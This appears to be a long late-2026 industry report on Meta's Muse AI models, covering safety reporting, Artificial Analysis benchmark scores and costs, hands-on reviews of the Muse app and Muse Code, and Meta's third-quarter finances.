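Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action. The Muse app has Sentinel for this, but developers who use the API have to build their own check. Building the check into the harness is safer than instructing the model to ask first, because a model can misread its instructions or fail to recognize that an action is irreversible. For example, the software can refuse to send a payment until the user clicks to confirm it. In July, Meta also advised developers to restrict their agents to a strict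 list of tools and to isolate the workspace, even though Spark 1.1 resisted prompt injection much better than 1.0.

### The promised report

Meta published an evaluation report of more than 100 pages for Spark 1.1, dated 9 July, the day of the release. It contains scores for rival models, results from outside attackers at the security firm Gray Swan, and interviews with the model about its training. Spark's contemplating mode, a different way of running an existing model, had its own safety report.

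Meta released Wonder with a model card and promised "a full report with additional safety evaluations". It is unclear whether Meta had published that report by early December. If it had not, customers had used Meta's strongest models for nearly eight weeks with less safety information than they had for the weaker Spark 1.1.

Under the older framework, Meta committed to publishing a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The first case on its list is new models trained from scratch, and Wonder, with its larger base, appears to be one. "Timely" allows some delay, and a late report doesn't mean that the testing was late. Meta must have run many tests to arrive at its ratings, but customers haven't seen them. The older framework also requires a report to explain why Meta considered its safeguards adequate. Outsiders would need that explanation to judge the "moderate or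 lower" rating.

Outsiders can do more when a developer publishes more detail, as Anthropic has for its recent models. Anthropic issued a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence behind one of Anthropic's chemical and biological ratings. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to create a new weapon. The reviewers noted that this conclusion depended on tests that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test they knew of for this threshold dated from May.

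Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new weapons, while Meta's older framework uses CB 2 for weapons equivalent to known ones and CB 3 for new ones. Spark 1.1's high rating on CB 2 therefore doesn't mean it had passed a threshold that Mythos 5.1 had not.

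## What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis chooses and runs its own tests, so its results don't depend on Meta's choice of benchmarks or settings. Scores on its Intelligence Index can only be compared with others from the same version, and the firm rebuilt much of the index twice between early September and November. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in early September, Muse Wonder scored 52 in October, and the same Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, but because of the rebuilds, these lower scores don't show that Meta's models got worse.

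### Nine tests in one score

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. The score is a weighted average of nine tests, according to the methodology page, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Tasks × attempts | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects with thousands of source files | 91 × 1 | Yes |
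| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Business workflows across several applications | 657 × 1 | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | 100 × 5 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 132 × 3 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Hard tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 × 3 | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research workflows in a terminal | 70 × 3 | No |
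| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, some of which a model should decline | 3,000 × 1 | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 × 1 | No |

A test is private if developers can't see the questions or the answers, which makes it hard to train a model on them. The private tests carry 60% of the weight. A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 0.5 points.

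Most of the scores are pass rates, with three exceptions. In AutomationBench, a model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes but scores zero if it violates a guardrail. For example, an agent that sent every invoice correctly but also emailed a customer it had been told not to contact would score zero. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, from comparisons between pairs of models. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for accuracy and one for not making up answers.

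Artificial Analysis runs every model in Stirrup, its own harness, for FrontierCode and CritPt, so one of the main doubts about Meta's SWE-Marathon comparison does not apply to these results. But a model trained mostly in its developer's harness may do worse in Stirrup than it does for the developer's customers.

### From 62 to 44

The index went through six versions between January and October:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Muse scores | Best score |
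|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | | Spark 1.0: 52 | 57 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder tests of agents | Spark 1.0: 43; 1.1: 51; 1.2: 54 | 61 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New graders | Spark 1.1: 53; 1.2: 57; **1.3: 62** | 66 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added; GPQA Diamond, a science test, dropped | | |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA added; two older tests dropped | Spark 1.3: 48; **Wonder: 52**; Wonder Full: 56 | 53, then 58 |
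| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science added; three tests dropped and three made harder or revised | Spark 1.3: 37; **Wonder: 44** | 58 |

The best score shown for version 4.0 is approximate.

The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April and 43 after Artificial Analysis switched its index to harder agent tests in June, though the model hadn't changed. Spark therefore improved more by September than the published scores of 52 and 62 suggest. Version 1.2 scored 11 points higher than 1.0 on one version of the index, and 1.3 scored 5 points higher than 1.2 on the next, for a total gain of about 16 points.

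On 6 August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the largest increase of any model. This is why published scores for Spark 1.2 include both 54 and 57.

Spark 1.3 kept its score of 62 for only two days. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking, a simulated customer service test, with AutomationBench and moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench. Spark 1.3 had led all models on τ³-Banking with 52%, and the firm's article on the model, "Meta reaches the frontier", had named its gains on that test as the biggest reason for its higher score. After the change, Spark 1.3 scored 48. The top score also fell, from 66 to 53, so Spark 1.3's gap to the top grew by only one point, from four to five.

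Wonder beats Spark 1.3 on both versions that include the two models, by 52 to 48 and by 44 to 37.

### The launch scores and access to Wonder Full

According to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, Wonder Full scored 56 at launch, tying with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for second place behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The standard Wonder scored 52. Wonder Full's result was Meta's best position since it rebuilt its AI work.

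These scores come from version 4.3 of the index and its minor updates. Astra's 53 is the score the firm had published for it on 7 September. Raschka, who copies the index into a gallery of model designs, found scores from version 4.3.2 still in use on 24 October.

Meta offered Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers, but Artificial Analysis almost certainly had more direct access. It published a Wonder Full score on GDP.pdf, in which a model gets a document and answers once, without tools. This test would be awkward to run through a coding agent. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) also acknowledges that Meta shared that earlier model before its release, and the firm scored the max version of Spark 1.3 while only Meta's partners could use it.

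Artificial Analysis still chose and ran the tests, so early access doesn't make the scores wrong, but it makes them hard to check because a Muse Code subscriber can't repeat the same run in Stirrup.

### Meta's position after version 5

The change of version in late October affected Meta's models very differently from its rivals':

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
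| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 at most | −6 or more |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 37 | −11 |

Wonder Full could have scored no higher than 50 on version 5, since Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Wonder Full had been three points ahead of Astra and was now at least seven behind.

The change in weighting is probably much of the reason. From version 4.3 to version 5, tests of office work and long documents fell from 45% of the index to 25%, while coding and science tests rose from 30% to 50%. These shares exclude the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The firm had reported that Spark's gains over the summer came mainly from agent work, so the new index gives less weight to what Meta had improved most.

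Another possibility is that Meta had tuned its models to the older tests. Private tests make up 60% of the new index's weight, up from 45%, and FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as the index, two weeks after Wonder. But Wonder does well on AutomationBench, which is private, and most models below the leaders score much lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it is private. The best open-weight model also fell further behind the leader, from 3 points to 12.

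The results on version 5 of the index don't support Meta's claim that its larger base models help on unfamiliar tasks. Wonder's lead over Spark 1.3 grew from four points on version 4.3 to seven on version 5, but the new tests spread all the models further apart. As a share of the gap between Spark 1.3 and Opus 5.5, Wonder's lead fell from 40% to a third, and Wonder Full's fell from 80% to at most 62%.

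### Results by subject

Wonder Full leads one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf, with a rounded score of 33%. The test has 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Astra scored 33.2% when Artificial Analysis added the test in September. Models attempt each task five times, for 500 attempts in total, so each attempt is worth 0.2 points. If Astra's result still stood in October, Wonder Full scored 33.4% and led by a single attempt.

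Of the nine benchmarks, AutomationBench is the closest to the office tasks in Meta's advertising. Wonder scored about 68%, level with Astra but ten points behind Gemini 4 Argon. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the much cheaper Muse Ember scored 68.1%. A company that wants to automate such workflows has little reason to pay for Wonder.

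Other companies' models hold the top scores in coding and science:

- Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode with 46%.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%.
- GPT-6 Astra leads both science tests, with 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% on the physics problems.

Wonder's overall score implies that it is far behind in at least some of these areas. It is 13 points below Astra on the index but level on AutomationBench, so the whole deficit comes from the other eight tests. If Wonder also matched Astra on AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, it would have to trail by an average of 17 points on the remaining tests.

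The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. Out of 100 questions, Ember gets about 21 right, declines 64 and gets about 14 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 17.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a rival of similar overall ability, gets about 35 right but has twice the hallucination rate. Spark 1.3 at the xhigh setting had moved in the same direction as Ember, declining more often than Spark 1.2, which lowered its accuracy by three points and also lowered its hallucination rate.

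Declining a question is usually better than inventing an answer, especially for an agent that can then look the fact up. But a model that declines trivia questions can still add an unsupported clause to a long legal report, so these results don't contradict the doubts about Wonder's legal work.

Spark 1.3 was also slow and wordy. The firm's page for Meta's older model lists it at 15.3 minutes per index task, against a median of 12.7 for models in its price range. It produced 123 million output tokens over the index, against a median of 65.4 million. At max effort, users wait about 30 seconds for an answer to start, compared with 10 seconds at xhigh.

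### What an index task costs

Because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use, Artificial Analysis also publishes a cost per task. As Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* explains, the firm adds up what each test cost in new input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers, divides by the number of tasks, and weights the result as in the index:

cost per task = Σ wᵢ · (Kᵢ / nᵢ)

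Here Kᵢ is the total token cost of test i, nᵢ is its number of tasks and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose an office project in AA-Briefcase costs $25 and a question in AA-Omniscience costs 2 cents. Both tests have a weight of 15%, so the first adds $3.75 to the cost per task and the second adds 0.3 cents. The cost per task mostly reflects long agent tasks, even though short questions make up nearly two thirds of the attempts.

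These are the costs on version 5:

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| **Muse Wonder, max** | **44** | **$6.95** |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

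Wonder compares badly here. Astra scores 13 points higher and costs less, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher at less than a fifth of Wonder's cost. Spark 1.3 also compares badly at the bottom of the range, since Ember scores within a point of it at a seventeenth of the cost.

Wonder costs about 50 times as much as Ember, almost entirely because of its higher token prices. Meta charges 40 times as much for Wonder's new input and output and 50 times as much for its cached input, so the two models must use roughly similar numbers of tokens.

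Ember and Haiku both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, but Haiku costs almost three times as much to run because Ember produces about a third as many output tokens and its cached input is 60% cheaper. Cached input accounts for most of the cost in the firm's agent tests, but buyers rarely look at that price first. For this reason, the research firm SemiAnalysis calls cost per task "the true north star metric".

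The cost of running a model can also rise without a price increase. Spark 1.3 at xhigh cost $0.55 per task in September, up from $0.40 for Spark 1.2 at the same token prices, mainly because Spark 1.3 used about 57% more input tokens in agent tests.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. Astra at max effort cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5. The $0.55 for Spark 1.3 in September and the $2.39 in the table come from different index versions and different effort settings.

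Whether Wonder's eight extra points are worth $6.81 more per task depends on the work. A developer could try Ember first and send only the failures to Wonder. If Ember handled half the tasks, the average cost would be about $3.62, a little over half of Wonder's. This only works if the developer can easily tell when Ember has failed, which is possible for code with good tests but not for a summary of someone's medical records.

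### The Coding Agent Index

Wonder Full does better in the firm's Coding Agent Index. Running in Muse Code, it scored 68.4, effectively tying with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a third of the time. This is the firm's most relevant result for people who pay for Wonder Full, because it covers the combination of model and tool they buy.

In November, Ember scored 46 in Muse Code, while Haiku 5.5 scored 37 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Luna scored 31 in Codex. Ember owed its lead to Terminal-Bench and questions about existing code. It trailed Haiku on FrontierCode in both Muse Code and Stirrup. Comparing Ember's 46 with Wonder Full's 68.4 is risky because Artificial Analysis may have changed the tests in between.

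On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon second on the Coding Agent Index, behind Opus 5.5, so Wonder Full was third at best.

### Rank by the end of November

Gemini 4 Carbon also took first place on the Intelligence Index that day, one day after version 5 appeared. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 moved into first place and GPT-6.2 Astra into second. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, slightly ahead of Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

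Those four models join the five that already led in October, so Wonder Full could rank tenth at best. The standard Wonder could rank no higher than twelfth, because Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, are also ahead of it.

Ranked by each company's best model, Meta fell from third in early September to fourth at best, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Wonder Full kept the four-point lead it had over Wonder in October, it would score about 48 on version 5, just enough to keep Meta ahead of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

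## Hands-on tests of Muse and Muse Code, September to December 2026

Most people who published hands-on tests in September and early October tried the Muse app, which had launched on Muse Spark 1.3 and did not yet run on Wonder. Their reviews describe an older model in Meta's harness. People could try Wonder only through the API or Muse Code, and most reports of it come from programmers in the first days after the launch.

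### Gizmodo's three errands

Wright (2026) tested the free version of the Muse app for *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, which the technology site Gizmodo published on the morning of 12 October. The app was connected to a personal Gmail account and Google Calendar. Wright doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly not Wonder, which Meta announced the same day and promised to subscribers first.

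Wright was going to a play that evening and wanted dinner for two at 6 pm, somewhere in Midtown Manhattan that wasn't too expensive. Muse suggested a Mediterranean place and, once Wright agreed, promptly booked a table and added the reservation to the calendar. Wright enjoyed watching the confirmation arrive and began to see the appeal. But the menu prices were well above the budget. After more messages and slow replies, Wright gave up and decided to walk into a favorite restaurant instead.

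Wright also wanted refunds from airlines after badly delayed flights meant paying for Lyft rides home in the middle of the night. Muse used screenshots of the receipts to draft emails that Wright found "courteous, but firm". But the airlines don't take refund requests by email. Muse mentioned this inside one of the drafts, where it was easy to miss, and added that Wright would have to paste the text into the airlines' websites. Wright filled in the forms by hand, using Muse's wording.

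The main task was to book flights for the holidays. Wright estimated that comparing round trips on Expedia would have taken about 20 minutes. With Muse, the task turned into a long conversation, and Wright kept scrolling back to find itineraries in earlier messages. The fares looked likely to exceed $1,000, so Wright wanted to check for unused miles on United's website, which prohibits bots. When a site blocks Muse, it prompts the user to take control of its browser. Wright did so, but the site still wouldn't accept the login.

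These problems have different causes, and a better model would fix only some of them:

| Problem | Likely cause | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant over budget | The model | Yes |
| Important note hidden in a draft | The model | Yes |
| Flight options scattered through a long chat | The model and the app's design | Partly |
| Slow replies | The model, the harness or busy servers | Perhaps |
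| No direct connection to Expedia | No link between the two services | No |
| United login refused | The website | No |

The restaurant is the model's clearest failure, since the request included the budget and Wright could check the menu online. The refund forms are harder to classify. Meta advertises form-filling, so Muse could perhaps have offered to complete them in its own browser. Either the airlines' sites would have blocked it or the model missed the option.

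The model probably had nothing to do with the United login, because a person was typing. Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, and websites can often detect that a connection comes from a data center.

### Android Authority's week

Radochia (2026) judged Muse much more favorably in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, published on 6 October by the phone news site Android Authority. He set Muse up to search for news on his interests every couple of hours, and after a few messages about what he wanted, he got a varied list of articles.

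Radochia, who collects vintage electronics, also had Muse scan eBay twice a day for good deals. Some items on the first list were in bad condition, and others weren't quite what he wanted. He told Muse to show only Buy It Now listings for items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, sorted by newest. After that it "worked perfectly", and he no longer spent half an hour searching in the evening.

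Muse looked through publicity emails in his Gmail account for offers of products to review. It found an important one he had missed, and tracked whether he had replied and what the agencies sent back.

All this used about 6% of Radochia's free weekly allowance per day, or 42% over a week. Paying users get far more, with 500 million tokens a week for $20 a month and 3 billion for $100. At Meta's standard API prices for Spark 1.3, the full weekly allowance on the $20 plan would cost $75 even if every token were cached input, the cheapest kind. Radochia thought the $20 plan was worth the money but couldn't imagine needing the $100 one.

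Muse gave both testers results that didn't suit their requests. Radochia lost little time because he could correct the instructions once and reuse them for 14 scans a week. If the correction took ten minutes, it took less than a minute per scan in the first week. Wright needed only one dinner booking, and Muse had already made it by the time the mistake came to light.

Radochia also didn't let Muse buy anything, and said he wasn't sure how comfortable he was with the idea. He therefore avoided most of the places where Wright got stuck.

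### Errands that end on someone else's website

Other tests of the app are similarly divided. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three errands: buying toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and reserving a table through Resy. Muse struggled with all three, and the time and access each required slowed it down. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse* is positive about using it to search several Gmail accounts at once. Its author has Muse sort the mail at 5 am every day, list the messages that need an answer, and send a reminder if they are still unanswered by 6 pm. Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* is also enthusiastic.

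| Test | Main tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MBI Deep Dives | Searching and sorting email | Favorable |
| PYMNTS | Toilet paper, a pizza, a restaurant table | Unfavorable |
| Radochia | News, eBay listings, email | Favorable |
| Tom's Guide | Ten automated tasks, including reminders and trip alerts | Favorable |
| Wright | A restaurant table, refunds, flights | Unfavorable |

Muse did well when it had to watch for something and report back, and badly when it had to complete a transaction on another company's website. There were only five tests, and the testers chose their own tasks, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A wrong item in a list wastes a few seconds, while a transaction has to be right in every detail and the website has to allow it.

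That cooperation is often missing. Two of the three errands in the PYMNTS test involved Amazon and Resy, and neither company wants agents as customers, so the third errand, the pizza, is a better test of what Muse can do.

Muse can book some flights through Duffel, a British company whose API gives it live access to airline systems, according to the travel news site PhocusWire. It can also use an airline's website in its browser, but Muse described Duffel as "usually the smoother route". Airlines differ on whether AI agents can book flights for customers. United doesn't allow it, and Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, advised travelers on what to do instead. Eight days later, easyJet announced that customers in the UK could authorize Muse to book for them. Airways' *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval* points out that the announcements don't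 explain how the checkout works.

An agreement like easyJet's could help Muse more than a better model would. Wonder might have found Wright a cheaper restaurant, but United would have refused Wonder too.

Good reviews of the app aren't evidence about the model either. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, called Muse "pretty great" in September, but specified that this meant the product and not the models behind it (Siegler, 2026, *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Spyglass). Siegler argued that a great product matters more now that many companies have great models.

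All these reviews may be out of date, because on 6 November Meta moved Muse's users to new versions of its existing models, trained with Wonder's help. *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Jonathan Bell, 2026), published in the design magazine Wallpaper on 28 November, described the app as part of a "more immersive and intrusive" generation of agents. To test whether the restaurant mistake persists, someone could ask Muse for thirty restaurants in different neighborhoods, each with a price limit, and check the menus without booking anything.

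### How Muse Code works

Muse Code runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It can also run in continuous integration, the automated checks that many software projects apply to every change. It started as a beta for macOS and Linux. The Apple news site 9to5Mac noted that, unlike Codex and Claude Code, it had no graphical app at launch.

Three built-in commands cover planning, criticism of the plan, and work toward a goal. Suppose, to invent a case, that a hotel's booking site shows the wrong day to customers in other time zones, and a developer wants to fix it:

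- **Planning.** The first command produces a plan, which might list the files to change, the order of the changes and the tests to run afterward.
- **Criticism.** The next command stress-tests the plan. It might find that the old bookings in the database have no time zone, which the plan ignored. The developer can correct this in a few minutes now, but it would take much longer after the agent had edited forty files.
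- **Pursuit of a goal.** With the last command, the developer sets a goal, such as passing every test in six time zones. The agent then edits, runs the tests and reads the errors until it gets there.

The agent can change files, run commands and hand parts of the work to subagents. According to Amplifying's *Muse Code*, the agent can also load skills (written instructions for a particular kind of job) and connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for this. Meta advertises that several agents coordinate on every task. This can save time, but each extra agent adds to token use.

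As Amplifying notes, Muse Code runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. The sandbox should block a command to delete a folder outside those limits, even if the model has misunderstood the task.

Muse Code also keeps a log of model calls, tool use, approvals and edits on the developer's computer, according to 9to5Mac. The approvals imply that some steps need the developer's consent. Muse Code can use the log to resume work after a crash, and the developer can use it to find out what went wrong, though only afterward. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code review* treats finding errors only afterward as a weakness and recommends first simulating an agent's work on past cases, a feature of the product eesel sells. Its example is a retailer whose eesel agent rewrote a tracking document instead of adding to it and wiped out the history. Programmers are less exposed to this mistake because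 most of them keep old versions of their files, but a command that changes a live database is much more dangerous.

### Programmers' first reports on Wonder

Muse Code had few visible users when Wonder arrived. On 12 October, Amplifying counted 568 public contributions on GitHub that named Muse Code as their source, and ranked it 25th of 40 terminal agents. A sample of 100 public commits, or saved changes, came from only five projects. These counts exclude private work and changes that don't credit the tool, but they help explain why detailed reports are scarce.

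For its comparison of 16 October, Le Recul went through 380 comments on Wonder and 613 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the launch discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and used only those that described concrete experience. Most people who said they had tried "Muse Wonder" had used the standard model, and several complained that they couldn't get Wonder Full. Their opinions therefore aren't evidence for or against Wonder Full's benchmark scores.

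The site Kingy.ai paid for a Muse Code subscription and tested Wonder Full on small but real projects, starting on launch day. It also tested Sonnet 5.5, but through Anthropic's API rather than in Claude Code, so any difference between the results could come from the tools as easily as from the models. Le Recul found no public test that compared the two models directly.

Subscribers reported problems with Muse Code in the first days, and it used up their allowances abnormally fast until Meta fixed the fault on 13 October. Cost figures from before then will underestimate how much work a subscription covers.

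The Rundown University published the exact prompts for its workshop exercise, so the test is easy to repeat. The standard Wonder, running at high effort in Muse Code 1.4.6, recognized an impossible request. The room was booked for three hours and the six activities already filled all 180 minutes, so nothing more could fit. Noticing this takes only simple addition, and Wonder edited no code. The exercise tests whether Wonder follows instructions, which is useful to know but far from the work people buy Muse Code to do.

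Le Recul recommended Sonnet 5.5 to most people. Claude Code starts at $20 a month and Wonder Full at $50, and Anthropic asks new users whether it may train on their data instead of assuming permission. Le Recul considered Wonder Full worth trying for people who program a lot, need speed and have no duty to keep their code confidential. The evidence for its speed is the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis. The early reports compare Wonder mainly with Claude, so they are less useful to programmers choosing between Muse Code and OpenAI's Codex.

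### Single trials and benchmark scores

A single trial can establish some things. Wright needed only one attempt to learn that United's site wouldn't accept a login from Muse's browser. A second attempt would very likely have failed too, because the site has a policy against bots. Wright also found problems that most benchmarks can't detect, such as a crucial note hidden in a draft. Benchmarks normally have no impatient user, and their test websites let the agent in.

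A single trial can't show how often a model succeeds. A model that passes three out of three independent tests could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, since at that rate it would pass all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). For ten out of ten, the same calculation gives 74%, which would still be too unreliable for booking flights.

Comparing two models is even harder. In Meta's results, Wonder Full completed 57.5% of SWE-Marathon projects and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 46.3%. If those rates were exactly right and a developer gave both models one such project, the possible results would be:

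| Result of one trial | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only Wonder Full succeeds | 31% |
| Only Opus 5.5 succeeds | 20% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 49% |

The weaker model would therefore look better in a fifth of all such trials. A tester would need about 310 separate projects for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an eleven-point difference. Two programmers could also reach opposite conclusions because they work on different kinds of projects. The Rundown University notes that in Meta's comparison, Wonder Full leads on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, while Opus 5.5 leads on ProgramBench, another coding test.

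A company choosing a tool can still learn a lot from its own tests. Agentpedia recommends keeping the project, task, budget, permissions and checks the same, changing only the model or only the harness, and repeating each trial. In its example of what happens otherwise, Spark 1.2 scored 82.9% on Terminal-Bench in Muse Code and 80% in a separate run by Artificial Analysis, and the difference could come from the harness or from chance.

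The Rundown University suggests including at least one job that the current model gets wrong. This is sensible, but the tester should also rerun the current model on that job. If the current model succeeds half the time on a kind of task, it will pass about half of the tasks it failed last week when it tries them again. A new model that is no better will also pass about half of them, and will seem to have improved.

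A small version of this test might run 20 tasks three times on each model, Wonder and Spark 1.3. At $3.16 per run for Wonder and $0.95 for Spark, as in the earlier example of a 19-call task, the 120 runs would cost about $247. Checking the results would cost more, since ten minutes for each run adds up to 20 hours of somebody's time. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so the company could detect a 20-point gap between the models but might easily miss a 10-point one.

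## Business stakes and competing releases, October to December 2026

Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly on servers, data centers and networks. It spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to the Fortune article *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Muse models account for only part of this spending, because Meta also needs computers to choose the posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. But Muse is the main new business Zuckerberg has offered investors in return.

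### The third quarter

Meta reported its third-quarter results on 21 October, nine days after the Wonder launch. The quarter ended on 30 September, so the results include three weeks of the Muse app and nothing from Wonder. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Meta (2026), Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

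| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.24 | 64.60 | +26% |
| Of which advertising | 50.08 | 63.06 | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | 30.71 | 51.61 | +68% |
| Costs without the legal charge | 30.71 | 41.72 | +36% |
| Operating income | 20.54 | 12.99 | −37% |
| Operating income without the legal charge | 20.54 | 22.88 | +11% |
| Capital spending | 19.4 | 34.91 | +80% |
| Free cash flow | 10.63 | −2.12 | |

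The $9.89 billion legal charge is for a settlement with US states over social media and teenagers' mental health. Even without it, costs grew faster than sales. Net income more than tripled, but only because a tax charge of nearly $16 billion had reduced it a year earlier.

*Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion in cash in the quarter, slightly less than the company spent on new equipment. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, was therefore slightly negative. Meta can afford this for a while, since it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities, though it also had $83.7 billion of debt. It plans to introduce a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could sell to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

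In July, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for the year. By October, it had raised the forecast to $175 billion to $179 billion. The increase is almost exactly the size of the settlement, so launching the Muse app and Wonder apparently did little to change Meta's expected spending for 2026. Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes* (2026) noted that the company gave no forecast for 2027 capital spending on the July call.

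### Ten million users

Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that Muse was downloaded 5 million times in its first 22 days, through the end of September. On the October call, 43 days after the launch, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. The two figures are consistent with a steady rate of about 230,000 people a day, but they count different things. Some people use Muse on the web or in WhatsApp without downloading the app, and others download it but never finish setting it up.

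Roughly 2.5 million people use it each day, about a quarter of those who set it up. Meta's other apps have 3.64 billion daily users.

According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged translation of the call, Zuckerberg also told analysts that Muse's retention, the share of people who keep coming back, was more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had started with. Osmonbekov's article seems to apply the comparison to the number of users, but Eastmoney's version must be right, because Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023.

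Wonder had not yet been released for the first 34 of the 43 days. According to Eastmoney, Zuckerberg said that Wonder had already improved Muse's answers and increased both use and retention. If so, at least some people had Wonder in the app by 21 October, although on launch day Meta had said only that it would arrive "soon". The remaining nine days were too few to show whether people would keep using the app for months, unless Meta had tested the model on users before the launch.

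### What the models would have to earn

Servers and buildings last for years, so the yearly cost is a better target than the full $140 billion. If the equipment lasts seven years on average, the 2026 spending costs $20 billion a year, before electricity, salaries or any profit. This table shows what it would take to bring in each $1 billion of that:

| Source of revenue | Needed for $1 billion a year |
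|---|---|
| Muse subscriptions at $20 a month | 4.2 million subscribers |
| Muse Code at $50 a month | 1.7 million subscribers |
| Wonder through the API | 316 million tasks at $3.16 each, the price of the earlier 19-call example |
| Fees on purchases, if Meta takes 3% | $33 billion of purchases |
| Advertising | A 0.4% increase in ad revenue |

To add $20 billion in revenue, Meta would need either an 8% increase in ad revenue or 83 million Muse subscribers, eight times the number of people who had set up the app by October. Meta also has to pay for the tokens subscribers use, while a more effective ad costs about the same to show.

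**Subscriptions and API sales.** According to Eastmoney, Zuckerberg argues that training a model is a large fixed cost, so once Meta has a leading model, it should sell as much use of it as it can at a high margin. Meta has therefore set up an enterprise business under CJ Desai, but it sells no API access to its best model, Wonder Full. It may lack the computing capacity. API customers can also compare prices easily, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Wonder on the Intelligence Index at a lower cost per task.

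Most people will use Muse for free, and Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale. Osmonbekov reports that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. That average includes travel, so a few flights could raise it far above the price of a typical order. Demand was high enough in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits.

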